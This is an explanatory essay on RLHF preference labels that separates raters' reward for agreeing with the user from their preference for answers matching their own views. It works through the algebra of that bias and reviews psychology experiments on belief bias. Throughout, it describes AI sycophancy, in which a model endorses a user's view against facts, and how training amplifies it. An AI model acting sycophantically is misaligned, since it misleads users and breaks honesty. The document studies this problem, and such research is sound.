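# Do Raters Favour AI Answers That Match Their Own Opinions?

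## Raters, users and answers: whose opinion can an answer match?

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on human opinion. A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of documents. People then read several of its answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer, and further training makes the model more likely to give that sort of answer. A preference label records one such judgment, either that a person preferred answer A to answer B on a given prompt or that they gave answer A a certain score. The person who gives the label is the rater. Labels also help to rank finished models.

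Raters usually have an opinion on a political or moral question before they read the answers, and that opinion may affect their labels. Researchers have paid more attention to a related possibility, that raters reward an answer for agreeing with what the user said. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the rater is sometimes also the user.

### From labels to a reward

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI turned labels into behaviour when it built InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that follows instructions. About 40 contractors did the rating. A contractor received between four and nine answers to one prompt and ranked them, and the researchers broke each ranking into pairs (four answers give six pairs, nine give 36). On these pairs they trained a reward model, a second model that takes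 in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training adjusts the numbers until the differences between them fit the raters' choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) is the reward for answer A. If raters choose one kind of answer over another 60 times in 100, the fitted gap in reward is the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. In the last step, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them without any human labelling, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

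Most rater mistakes do limited harm. A misclick is as likely to help one answer as the other, so over thousands of labels misclicks add noise to the reward without biasing it. A preference that many raters share does bias it. InstructGPT, for example, sometimes hedged at length over simple questions that had a fairly clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their own instructions were the cause. They had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows, so contractors may have rewarded hedging itself, and the reward model may have learned that preference. They did not test this explanation.

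The last training step can also amplify raters' preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this mathematically for sycophancy, defined as endorsing a user's stated or implied view even when it conflicts with the facts or with sound judgment. In the paper's idealised version of training, the final model gives an answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours high-reward answers. Suppose that the original model agrees with users in half its answers and that agreeing answers all earn 0.41 more reward than other answers. With β at 1, the trained model agrees 60% of the time, which matches the raters' preference. With β at 5, it agrees about 88% of the time.

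Those figures are only an illustration, but Shapira and colleagues also ran an experiment. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of factual questions in which the user leaned towards a wrong answer, then scored the replies with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers sampled several answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest score, agreement rose on those prompts as the number of samples grew, and fell on the others. Optimisation therefore strengthens a reward model's existing preference, whether for agreement or correction. The experiment cannot show why the raters whose judgements trained those reward models chose as they did.

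The labels record which response a rater preferred "but not why" (*From Constitutions to Control*, 2026), so they don't show whether the answer matched the rater's own opinion either. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls the general problem hidden context, meaning any information that affects the labels but that the reward model does not receive as input. The rater's prior view fits this definition well, since a standard reward model receives the prompt and the answer but no information about the rater.

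Checking whether raters agree with each other, a common test of label quality, does little to reveal a bias towards opinions they share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that if the same working conditions bias all the raters under strain in the same direction, a check for disagreement will miss it. The same should be true of shared opinions. If nearly everyone on a team opposed the death penalty, their labels on the subject would be consistent, and the check would miss any bias towards that view.

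### Three positions on one question

Take a user who asks an assistant whether their country should abolish the death penalty. Three positions are in play.

The user's stated opinion is the view that the prompt expresses. A user may write "I think we should abolish the death penalty, am I right?", argue for keeping it, or ask about it without giving a view. Wording can also imply an opinion. "Why do we still let the state kill people?" makes the user's view clear without "I think". Shapira and colleagues count both implied and explicit stances. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) also did so in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, combining explicitly and implicitly stated beliefs into one measure when they looked for agreement in preference labels.

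The rater's prior view is what the rater thought about the death penalty before reading any answer. The answer also has a position. It may argue for abolishing the penalty, argue for keeping it, or set out both cases without taking a side.

| Prompt states | Rater's prior view | Answer argues for abolition | Answer argues for keeping | Answer takes no side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolish | Abolish | agrees with user and rater | contradicts user and rater | agrees with nobody, contradicts nobody |
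| Abolish | Keep | agrees with user, contradicts rater | agrees with rater, contradicts user | agrees with nobody, contradicts nobody |
| Keep | Abolish | agrees with rater, contradicts user | agrees with user, contradicts rater | agrees with nobody, contradicts nobody |
| Keep | Keep | contradicts user and rater | agrees with user and rater | agrees with nobody, contradicts nobody |
| No opinion | Abolish | agrees with rater | contradicts rater | agrees with nobody, contradicts nobody |
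| No opinion | Keep | contradicts rater | agrees with rater | agrees with nobody, contradicts nobody |

Some raters have no view on the death penalty. An answer they rate can match only the user's opinion, and only if the prompt states one.

The balanced answers in the right-hand column are hard to classify in practice. A convinced abolitionist may find a balanced answer fair, or may find it evasive because it seems to give both sides equal respect. Shapira and colleagues point out that neutrality is hard to distinguish from soft endorsement when a stance is only implied. A study that sorts answers into "agrees with the user" and "does not" groups the balanced answer with the one that tells the user they are wrong.

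The agreement premium is the extra preference an answer gets, all else equal, for agreeing with the user's stated opinion. Measuring it requires changing what the prompt says while holding the rater's view fixed. The congruence effect is the extra preference an answer gets, all else equal, for rater congruence, meaning that its position matches the rater's prior view. Measuring this effect requires varying the rater's view while keeping the prompt the same.

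Shapira and colleagues describe two possible reasons why raters would reward agreement with the user. A rater may favour the reply that seems more supportive or face-saving for the user, without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater may favour the reply that matches their own belief, which the user happens to share. Shapira and colleagues call this second reason self-agreement.

When the user and the rater disagree, the rater's preference for answers that match the user's opinion works against the preference for answers that match the rater's own. Take an invented example with two equally well-written answers, one for abolishing the death penalty and one for keeping it. If the user favours abolition and the rater has no view, the abolition answer wins 60 times in 100. If the prompt states no opinion and the rater favours abolition, it wins 65 times in 100. If the two effects add up on the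 reward scale, which they need not, the abolition answer wins about 74 times in 100 when both user and rater favour abolition, and about 45 times in 100 when the user favours abolition but the rater favours keeping the penalty. Someone who saw only the labels from this last case would think that raters mildly dislike agreement with the user, although the example assumes that every rater likes it.

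The effects would also produce different assistants. An agreement premium rewards an assistant for telling abolitionists that abolition is right and telling their opponents that it is wrong. If raters are judging other people's questions and most of them oppose the death penalty, a congruence effect rewards the assistant for arguing for abolition, whoever is asking.

### Who wrote the prompt

The rater and the user are often the same person. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how this works on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models. A visitor writes a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used the same arrangement for research in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Their 1,500 participants chose their own topics, but were asked to include something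 on which people in their community would disagree. They then scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

When the user is also the rater and sincerely writes that the death penalty should be abolished, the user's stated opinion is the same as the rater's prior view. The two rows of the table in which user and rater disagree no longer apply. Every answer that agrees with the user also agrees with the rater, so no number of labels on opinionated prompts can show which kind of agreement led the rater to prefer an answer. The stated opinion and the prior view can still differ when people try out views they do not hold to see how the model responds. People who ask neutral questions also still have views, so on neutral prompts the congruence effect can operate without an agreement premium.

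In another arrangement, the rater plays a user by writing prompts. Because the worker writes them for pay, the opinions in them may be the worker's own, borrowed or made up. OpenAI's contractors had to write some of the prompts used to train the first InstructGPT models, including prompts to fit uses that people had named when they applied for access. The opinion stated in such a prompt sometimes matches the rater's own, but nobody recorded how often.

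Some datasets do not clearly belong to one arrangement. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that crowdworkers for Anthropic's HH-RLHF data wrote messages on "any topic of interest" and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. This suggests that they asked questions of their own, but in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) describe the same workers as being in a "simulated user role". Both descriptions may be right, for different messages. A worker who picks the death penalty because it makes for a lively conversation could argue for it one day and against it the next. In another part of the project, Anthropic asked workers to trick the model into harmful replies, and a message written for that purpose is poor evidence of what its author believes.

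In the remaining arrangement, the rater judges a stranger's conversation. Most of the prompts for InstructGPT came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors had to infer what each customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues note that the contractors "are not the users" and could misread them, and that contractors' beliefs and personal history may affect their labels on tasks that involve value judgments. The user and rater share an opinion only by chance, at a rate that depends on who uses the assistant and whom the company hires, so every row of the table can occur. But because of cost, most of these comparisons had only one rater, so they can't be used to compare how a supporter and an opponent of the death penalty judged the same pair of answers.

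One dataset can mix prompts written by its raters with prompts supplied to them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that annotators of the Community Alignment dataset rated answers both to ready-made opening prompts and to their own, and wrote every later message themselves.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that if self-agreement contributes much to the reward for agreeing, labels from people who wrote the prompt should yield more sycophantic models than labels from independent raters. The conjecture is sensible, but comparing existing datasets would not settle it, because they also differ in their raters, prompts and instructions. With independent raters, the congruence effect would remain but would no longer be tied to the user's opinion. If half the raters favour abolition and half oppose it, their preferences roughly cancel out in the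 reward. If most of them favour it, the reward leans towards abolition whatever the user believes, which is a bias but not sycophancy.

### Party, issue and plain truth

Few projects ask raters about the death penalty, and asking about party or ideology is much easier. A researcher can then guess the rater's view. For example, an answer in favour of keeping the death penalty probably suits a conservative voter. Partisan congruence is a match based on such a guess. The guess is wrong for a conservative who opposes executions on religious grounds, and for a left-wing voter who would keep them for the worst murders. Both raters disagree with the answer that counts as a match by party.

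Such wrong guesses would usually make the congruence effect look smaller than it is. But party can also affect ratings in ways unrelated to a rater's opinion on the issue. A conservative rater may like an answer because it cites the police or talks about law and order, whatever it concludes about executions. A preference for answers from one's own political side is therefore only indirect evidence of congruence on the issue.

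A preference for correct answers is different from a congruence effect but can look exactly like one. Suppose a user writes that France still has the death penalty. One answer agrees, and the other explains that France abolished it in 1981. A rater who already knew this picks the correction. The choice matches the rater's prior view, so it looks like rater congruence, but that view is true, and a rater with no attachment to it who looked up the date would have chosen the same answer. A rater who shares the user's mistake is more informative. If that rater prefers the answer that repeats the mistake, a preference for accuracy cannot be the reason, although the rater may sincerely believe that they are rewarding accuracy.

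The same caution applies to agreement with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not count agreement with a valid claim as sycophancy. They put claims that rest on faith, values or moral frameworks in a separate category, because checking those against evidence would be inappropriate. Sharma and colleagues found that preference labels reward both truthful answers and answers that match the user's beliefs, so the same data can reflect both preferences.

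Whether a country should abolish the death penalty is largely a question of values, so a rater's preference for one answer cannot be explained by knowing which answer is right. But actual answers usually mix values with factual claims. An answer in favour of keeping the penalty will often claim that executions deter murder, and a rater who marks it down may be objecting to its conclusion or to its evidence.

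## How a rater's own opinion distorts estimates of the agreement premium

A researcher who has prompts, answers and preference labels, but no record of the raters' opinions, can try to estimate the agreement premium. The obvious method is to take pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other contradicts them, and count how often raters prefer the agreeing answer. But the congruence effect also changes this count, by an amount that depends on how often the raters shared the user's opinion. Under a few assumptions, simple algebra gives that amount.

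### Deriving the formula

Suppose a prompt states an opinion on the death penalty, and a rater compares an answer arguing for abolition with one arguing for keeping the penalty. The judgment scores +1 if the rater prefers the answer that agrees with the prompt, −1 if they prefer the other, and 0 for a tie. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) codes preferences between two responses this way. The average score over many judgments is the agreeing answer's win–loss margin. If that answer wins 57 times in 100 and loses 43 times, the margin is 0.14, or 14 points.

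Let s be the agreement premium, the margin by which a rater with no view prefers the answer that agrees with the prompt. Let c be the congruence effect, the margin by which a rater prefers the answer that matches their own view when the prompt states no opinion.

With a rater who shares the prompt's opinion, the agreeing answer's expected margin is s + c. With a rater who holds the opposite opinion, it is s − c. The opinion overlap, p, is the share of judgments in which the rater shares the prompt's opinion. Averaging over all the judgments gives:

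measured margin = p(s + c) + (1 − p)(s − c) = s + (2p − 1)c

The measured margin is the true premium plus a fraction of the congruence effect. The fraction is the share of judgments in which the rater agrees with the prompt, minus the share in which they disagree.

Statisticians call this kind of error omitted-variable bias. If an analysis leaves out a factor that affects the outcome, the estimated effects of correlated factors include part of its effect. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) warn that analyses of preference labels have this bias when they leave out any factor that influences raters' rewards. Here the omitted factor is the rater's prior view, and 2p − 1 measures how closely it tracks the user's opinion, from 1 when the two always match to −1 when they never do.

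The formula assumes that the effects are additive, so that the premium is the same whether or not the rater shares the user's opinion, and that the two answers are equally good in every other respect. It also assumes that every rater takes one side or the other, but this assumption is easy to drop. Raters with no view contribute only s, so one can replace 2p − 1 with the share of raters who agree with the prompt minus the share who disagree.

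Adding margins cannot be exactly right for large effects, because no margin can exceed 100 points. For small effects the error is small. If s is 4 points and c is 10, adding them as margins gives 14, and adding them on the reward scale gives 13.9.

### The same premium measured four ways

Every row uses those values, with a true premium of 4 points and a congruence effect of 10, and only the opinion overlap changes.

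| Opinion overlap | Calculation | Measured margin | Agreeing answer wins (no ties) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 + (1 × 10) | 14 points | 57 in 100 |
| 80% | 4 + (0.6 × 10) | 10 points | 55 in 100 |
| 50% | 4 + (0 × 10) | 4 points | 52 in 100 |
| 20% | 4 − (0.6 × 10) | −2 points | 49 in 100 |

If 100% of raters share the opinion in the prompt, the whole congruence effect counts as agreement with the user, and the measured premium is three and a half times the true one. This is nearly the case when people write sincere messages and then rate the replies. It was probably also nearly the case for the crowdworkers in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* when they expressed a real opinion.

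If raters share the user's opinion in 80 of 100 judgments, the congruence effect helps the agreeing answer in those 80 and hurts it in the other 20. The net benefit, equivalent to 60 judgments, adds 6 points to the estimated agreement premium. Raters who have never met the users could produce this result if most people in both groups hold the same opinion.

At 50%, the two kinds of judgment cancel and the measured premium is correct. Each rater still favours their own side by 10 points, but this bias does not show up in the average.

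When only 20% of raters agree with the prompt, the other raters' dislike of its position outweighs the premium, so the measured premium has the wrong sign.

Researchers seldom know the overlap between raters' and users' opinions. Over 95% of the prompts in *HelpSteer2* (2024) came from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users post their conversations, and separate annotators scored the responses. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) drew on more than 13,000 volunteers and made writing prompts and ranking replies separate tasks. In both cases the rater and the user can be different people, but this does not make the overlap 50%, because volunteers for an open-source AI project may well share many opinions. Since the overlap can differ between datasets, two datasets could yield agreement margins of 14 and 4 points even if their raters had the same preferences.

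Sharma and colleagues had crowdworkers judge replies to someone else's prompt, so the overlap was very different from when people rate their own chats. Each prompt contained a misconception stated by a user, and the crowdworkers compared a reply that endorsed it with one that corrected it. The overlap was the share of crowdworkers who also believed the misconception. They generally preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, meaning those that Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true. More crowdworkers may have believed the harder ones, which would raise the overlap, or the false replies may have been more convincing. The preferences alone are consistent with both explanations.

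### Why more labels do not help when raters state their own views

If every rater states their own view in the prompt, the overlap is 100% and the data determine only the sum of the premium and the congruence effect, s + c. A margin of 14 points could come from a premium of 4 and a congruence effect of 10, a premium of 14 and no congruence effect, or no premium and a congruence effect of 14. All these combinations predict the same preferences on every opinionated prompt, so more labels would only make the estimate of the sum more precise.

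Controlling for other features of the answers does not help either. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how each one affected preference labels with the others held fixed. This can keep the effect of truthfulness from being mistaken for an effect of agreement, but it cannot separate agreement with the user from agreement with a rater who holds the same opinion.

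The general condition, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call positivity, is that every combination of the relevant factors must have some chance of appearing in the data. If two factors are perfectly correlated, their effects cannot be separated. Sharma and colleagues faced a mild version of this problem. Their separate estimates for the effects of explicit and implicit user beliefs were correlated (at −0.3) and potentially unreliable, so they merged the two effects. When sincere users rate their own chats, s + c is a combined effect of the same kind.

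The problem becomes solvable once some raters disagree with the prompt and the researcher knows which ones. In the example, the agreeing answer has a margin of 14 points among raters who share the prompt's opinion and −6 among those who oppose it. This gives two equations:

s + c = 14
s − c = −6

The agreement premium is half the sum of the two margins, (14 − 6)/2 = 4. The congruence effect is half their difference, (14 + 6)/2 = 10. The groups need not be the same size, because the calculation gives each group's margin equal weight.

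The estimated premium is less precise when one group is much smaller than the other. With 10,000 independent judgments split evenly between the groups, its standard error is about 1 point. If only 5% of the judgments come from raters who disagree with the prompt, the standard error rises to about 2.3 points. At 1% it is about 5 points, which is larger than the premium itself, so the groups can still be compared but the estimate is too imprecise to be useful.

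Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found a similar problem when they trained reward models on answers scored for truthfulness and for following instructions. They generated preference labels from a known formula that used both scores, and varied how strongly the scores were correlated in the training data. On test pairs that reversed the usual relationship between the scores, accuracy was 64.5% when the scores had been uncorrelated in training and 57.8% when the correlation had been 0.9. On new pairs that resembled the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary test would have missed most of the loss. The same could happen with a reward model that did not distinguish the user's opinion from the rater's.

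The researcher also has to know which raters disagreed, and any errors in recording their views would put some raters in the wrong group. This information is hard to recover from the labels afterwards. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated two raters with opposite tastes and pooled their labels without identifying who gave each one. They separated the two sets of preferences in a toy example with a single variable, but the same method failed with language models.

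### Interactions and unequal answers

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that features of a prompt rarely have a purely additive effect on how people value an answer. For example, people may want a summary to be more concise than a piece of creative writing. The agreement premium could likewise depend on the rater's own opinion. A rater who shares the user's opinion may enjoy seeing the user supported, while one who finds it repugnant may care much less about the user's feelings.

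Suppose the premium is 6 points among raters who share the prompt's opinion and 2 points among those who oppose it, and the congruence effect is 10 points. The two margins are then 16 and −8. Half their sum is still 4, the average of the two premiums, but half their difference is 12, which overstates the congruence effect by 2 points. Two margins are not enough to determine three unknowns, so the researcher needs another measurement, such as the margin on prompts that state no opinion. On those prompts, the answer matching the rater's view has a margin of 10. Adding an opinion to the prompt moves the margin from 10 to 16 for raters who share it and from −10 to −8 for raters who oppose it, and these changes of 6 and 2 points are the two premiums.

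A difference in quality between the answers can also distort the estimated premium. Suppose that every prompt favours abolition and that the abolition answer is better written, which earns it 6 extra points from every rater. With the original premium of 4, the margins become 20 and 0. Half the difference is still 10, so the estimate of the congruence effect doesn't change. Half the sum is also 10, but 6 of those points reflect better writing rather than agreement with the user. If equal numbers of prompts favour each side and raters see the same two answers each time, the writing advantage cancels out, because the better answer agrees with the user only half the time.

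The model may write more fluently when it supports the user than when it contradicts them, whichever side the user takes. That difference does not cancel, and it becomes part of s however many prompts the study has. Researchers could ask raters to score the writing and then adjust for their scores. But if raters think an argument is well written because they agree with it, their scores reflect the congruence effect, and the adjustment would remove part of what the researchers want to measure.

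### When most raters lean one way

The 80% and 20% rows in the table can both apply to the same group of raters. Suppose 80% of the raters favour abolition and they judge prompts written by other people. If a prompt favours abolition, the overlap is 80% and the agreeing answer leads by 10 points. If a prompt favours keeping the penalty, the overlap is 20% and the agreeing answer trails by 2 points.

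If the prompts divide equally between the two sides, the answer that agrees with the user leads by an average of 4 points, which is the true premium. The labels still favour abolition, because the abolition answer leads by 10 points when the user favours abolition and by 2 when the user opposes it.

On a prompt that states no opinion, only the congruence effect remains. The abolition answer gains 10 points among the 80% of raters who favour abolition and loses 10 among the rest:

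(0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 10) = 6 points

More generally, if a share m of the raters holds a view, the answer that takes that view leads by (2m − 1)c on neutral prompts. A 6-point lead means only 53 wins in 100, but training can amplify it. If β, the strength of optimisation, were 5, the idealised training that Shapira and colleagues analyse would take a model from arguing for abolition half the time to doing so about 65% of the time, even though nobody who asked the question had expressed an opinion.

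*Distributional Preference Learning* gives a hypothetical example of a one-sided group. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. High-income customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less, and students who need the information are less likely to get it. The reward model cannot observe this difference in what customers find useful, just as it cannot observe the difference in belief between supporters and opponents of the death penalty.

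The same paper proves that standard reward learning ranks answers by how often they beat the alternatives, averaged over all raters. It also proves that comparisons alone cannot in general be used to determine which answer has the highest average value to the raters. A label records which answer someone preferred, but not how strongly. If 80% of raters mildly favour abolition and 20% feel strongly that the penalty should stay, their labels may look the same as those of a group in which everyone cares equally.

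An evenly divided group avoids the lean, but a model trained on its pooled labels may learn a compromise that nobody likes. Dumoulin and colleagues imagine one rater who likes iced coffee and another who likes hot coffee, whose combined labels teach a model to serve lukewarm coffee. Raters with opposing views on the death penalty could conceivably push an assistant towards noncommittal answers in the same way. Some readers would welcome such answers, though, so the analogy is imperfect.

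Comparing prompts on opposite sides of an issue can reveal when a group of raters is one-sided. Shapira and colleagues point out that a bias towards endorsing the user can be positive for prompts with opposing stances on the same topic. In the example, the agreement margin changes from 10 to −2 when the prompt changes sides, which an equal premium for everyone could not explain. But the comparison is uninformative when people rate replies to their own prompts. If s were zero and c were 14, supporters and opponents of abolition would each prefer the answer on their own side by 14 points. Both groups would therefore favour the answer that agreed with the prompt, even though nobody valued agreement with the user as such.

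Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend allocating prompts and responses at random across a representative group of raters. This gives prompts on both sides the same mix of raters, but it doesn't ensure that raters' opinions match the prompt's in 50% of judgments. If 80% of the raters and 80% of the prompts favour abolition, they match in 68% of judgments (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and counting wins for agreement gives a margin of 7.6 points. Because the mix of raters is the same, the researcher can instead compare the abolition answer's lead when the prompt supports abolition with its lead when the prompt opposes it. The lead is 10 points in the first case and 2 points in the second, and half the difference is the true premium of 4 points.

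### Does the distinction matter when users rate their own chats?

One might object that the source of the preference hardly matters when users rate their own conversations. Suppose a user writes that the death penalty should be abolished, then favours the agreeing answer by 14 points. Whether 4 of those points or all 14 come from a taste for agreement with the user, the reward model will correctly predict what such people prefer, which is enough if the finished assistant will serve people like them.

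The objection holds for sincere, opinionated prompts from users who resemble the raters. It fails if any of those conditions changes, for example if the questions are neutral. Suppose 80% of the people who rated their own chats favoured abolition, and the company releases the assistant in a country where 30% do. On neutral prompts, the raters' labels put the abolition answer 6 points ahead, whereas the new users would have favoured the opposite answer by 4. The reward model cannot adjust for this because a neutral question contains no sign of the user's opinion.

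The objection also fails for users who state opinions they do not hold. The reward model has learned from sincere users that agreement is worth 14 points, but in the example, an opponent of abolition who writes as a supporter would prefer the disagreeing answer by 6 points. A similar mismatch arises when people other than the user read the answer, such as when a newspaper publishes an assistant's replies to readers' letters. If half the newspaper's readers share the letter writer's opinion, the audience as a whole prefers agreement by an average of only 4 points.

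Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated a shift of this kind with Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the two groups had written different sorts of prompts. The researchers used a version of the data with synthetic labels for the missing combinations and varied how often a rater's objective matched the type of prompt. When it always matched, three kinds of reward model did well on matching cases but scored just under 55% on mismatched ones, where guessing would score 50%. All three improved as mismatched cases became more common in training. The raters differed in their instructions, not their politics, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the problem would be for opinions. However, its reward models received the rater's objective as an input, an advantage that standard ones lack.

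The split between s and c also matters to a company that wants to reduce sycophancy. Suppose it stops using ratings from the people who wrote the prompts and hires independent raters, half of whom share the opinion in any given prompt. If the original 14-point margin was a premium of 4 plus a congruence effect of 10, the margin falls to 4. If it was all premium, it stays at 14, and the company has paid for new raters without solving the problem. The company cannot tell from the original raters' labels which result to expect.

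Such a change might alter the premium as well as the overlap. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), in which participants rated other people's conversations with chatbots, raises the possibility that outsiders who are not being flattered notice sycophancy more and judge it less favourably. People who think what they said makes sense may see it as appropriate agreement. If that is right, s is smaller for independent raters than for users. A fall from 14 points to 2 could then combine a 10-point drop from the lower overlap with a 2-point drop in the premium itself, and the company would need to know the raters' own views to separate the two.

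## Psychology experiments on prior belief and judged argument quality

Long before anyone rated AI answers, psychologists were running experiments that can test whether people have a congruence effect and how large it is. They record what people believe about an issue, show them arguments or studies on it, and ask how good each one is. These experiments don't involve a user who has stated an opinion, so if people rate their own side higher, it can't be because they want an answer to agree with the user.

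### The classic experiments

In 1979 the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford students about the death penalty and picked 48 with firm views, half in favour and half against. Guess and Coppock (2020) describe the rest of the experiment in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared states. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so neither side always had the better method. After reading criticisms of each study, the students rated how well it had been done, from −8 to 8.

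Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points higher than the other study, and opponents rated it 1.8 points lower. In the two-group calculation from the previous section, half the difference between these gaps, 2.45 points, is the effect of matching the rater's view. Half their sum, 0.65 points, is a general advantage for the study that found deterrence. Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment online in 2014 with 118 people and the same questions. Their gaps were 3.24 and −2.81 points, so the effect of matching was about 3 points.

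Lord, Ross and Lepper's other conclusion, that reading mixed evidence made each group more extreme, has held up less well. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that such polarisation happens but is infrequent. Guess and Coppock point out that the original experiment had no control group. When they randomly assigned people to read different amounts of evidence for each side, people on both sides shifted their views in the direction of the evidence they had read. People can therefore give a study a low rating and still learn from it, but a preference label records only the rating.

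Stanovich and West (1997) had people judge arguments instead of studies. In their Argument Evaluation Test, people read one-sentence arguments within a dialogue and rate how strong each one is. The researchers decided which arguments were strong, and ratings from eight philosophy experts later confirmed their choices. According to Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, participants' beliefs predicted their ratings better than the actual strength of the arguments did.

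In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) ran two experiments, with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University. They recorded the students' views on gun control or affirmative action, then had them rate eight arguments on the issue, four on each side, from 0 to 100. The arguments came from political parties and from interest groups such as the National Rifle Association, and the researchers edited them to be similar in length and complexity. They repeatedly told the students to be fair and set their feelings aside, and told them they would have to explain the controversy to other students.

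Students who were told to be objective still rated arguments for their own side as stronger. The effect was most consistent among those who felt strongly about the issue and those who knew a lot about politics. The instructions may have reduced the effect, but every student received them, so there is no comparison group.

### The Everyday Belief Bias Task

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Much of the research on it uses syllogisms or single sentences, which are quite unlike the arguments people meet online. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2025), of University College London, instead used short political arguments in their Everyday Belief Bias Task. *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* reports three experiments with the task.

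The task has two parts. Participants first rate eight political claims on a seven-point scale from "extremely false" to "extremely true". In the version that Deans-Browne and colleagues describe, the four left-leaning claims are that human activity is primarily responsible for climate change, that abortion should be legal in the US, that kneeling during the national anthem is an appropriate protest and that private prisons are badly run. The four right-leaning claims are that continued fracking is in America's interest, that "three strikes" laws are an appropriate way to punish repeat offenders, that further gun control is unnecessary and that cancel culture is bad for society.

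Participants then read only one argument about each claim and rate the argument's quality on a six-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". Four of the arguments support their claims and four oppose them.

The good arguments gave solid evidence for their conclusions and mostly summarised cases from ProCon.org, a non-partisan website. In the first two experiments, the bad arguments reworded the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. According to Hedrih's (2025) news report on the research, *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, 49 people, mostly Democrats, compared the good and bad versions side by side beforehand to check that the good ones seemed better.

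In the first experiment, participants rated good arguments above bad ones, but their own beliefs had a larger effect on the ratings. Hedrih puts the effect of belief at roughly three times that of quality, while Deans-Browne and colleagues, describing the earlier work, put it at about 2.5 times. The original paper's abstract gives no ratio. It reports that the largest effect of belief exceeded the largest effect of quality, but concludes only that beliefs play "at least as large a role" as quality.

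Deans-Browne and colleagues give fuller numbers for their 2024 replication, which had 152 American participants. This time they used two kinds of bad argument. An authority-based argument relied on a well-known figure's endorsement, such as Joe Biden's support for abortion rights. An inconsistent argument had a point for the other side between points for its own. In one example, the first point was that abortions are safe and protect women's health, the second was that abortion treats human lives as disposable, and the third was women's bodily autonomy. The conclusion was that abortion should be legal. Every argument was 75 words long.

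For each step up the belief scale, participants rated arguments for the claim 0.30 points higher on average and arguments against it 0.35 points lower. The belief scale has six steps from end to end, so two people at opposite ends would differ by about 1.8 points on an argument for the claim and 2.1 points on an argument against it, or 1.95 on average. This is a large disagreement about the same 75-word argument, because the six-point quality scale spans only five points from lowest to highest rating.

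Participants rated good arguments 0.79 points above inconsistent ones and 1.45 points above authority-based ones. Belief affected ratings about equally for all three kinds, so supporters and opponents both rated better arguments higher, but the gap between their ratings stayed about the same.

A later experiment found a smaller effect of belief. In *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025), 112 people rated arguments by how well the evidence supported the conclusion. Ratings rose by 0.20 points for each step on the belief scale, or 1.2 points across the whole scale, while good arguments scored 0.68 points higher than inconsistent ones.

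All the experiments with this task come from one research group. FORRT's *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only one replication, the group's own 2024 study. The classic experiments used different materials and scales, but they are better evidence that the general pattern does not depend on one laboratory.

### The order of the questions and the wording of the arguments

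Asking participants about their beliefs before showing them the arguments could itself lead them to rate arguments they agree with more highly. Participants who have just said that abortion should be legal may think the researchers want their opinions to count, or may feel that they should be consistent. If participants are asked afterwards, a persuasive argument might already have changed their minds. Their new belief would then match their high rating even though the belief did not cause the rating.

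In Deans-Browne and Singmann's second experiment, half the participants reported their beliefs before rating the arguments and half reported them afterwards. Hedrih reports that the results matched those of the first experiment and that the order did not seem to affect the ratings. An explanation that applies to only one order therefore cannot easily account for the whole effect. The finding is useful to anyone who wants to survey raters before they label AI answers.

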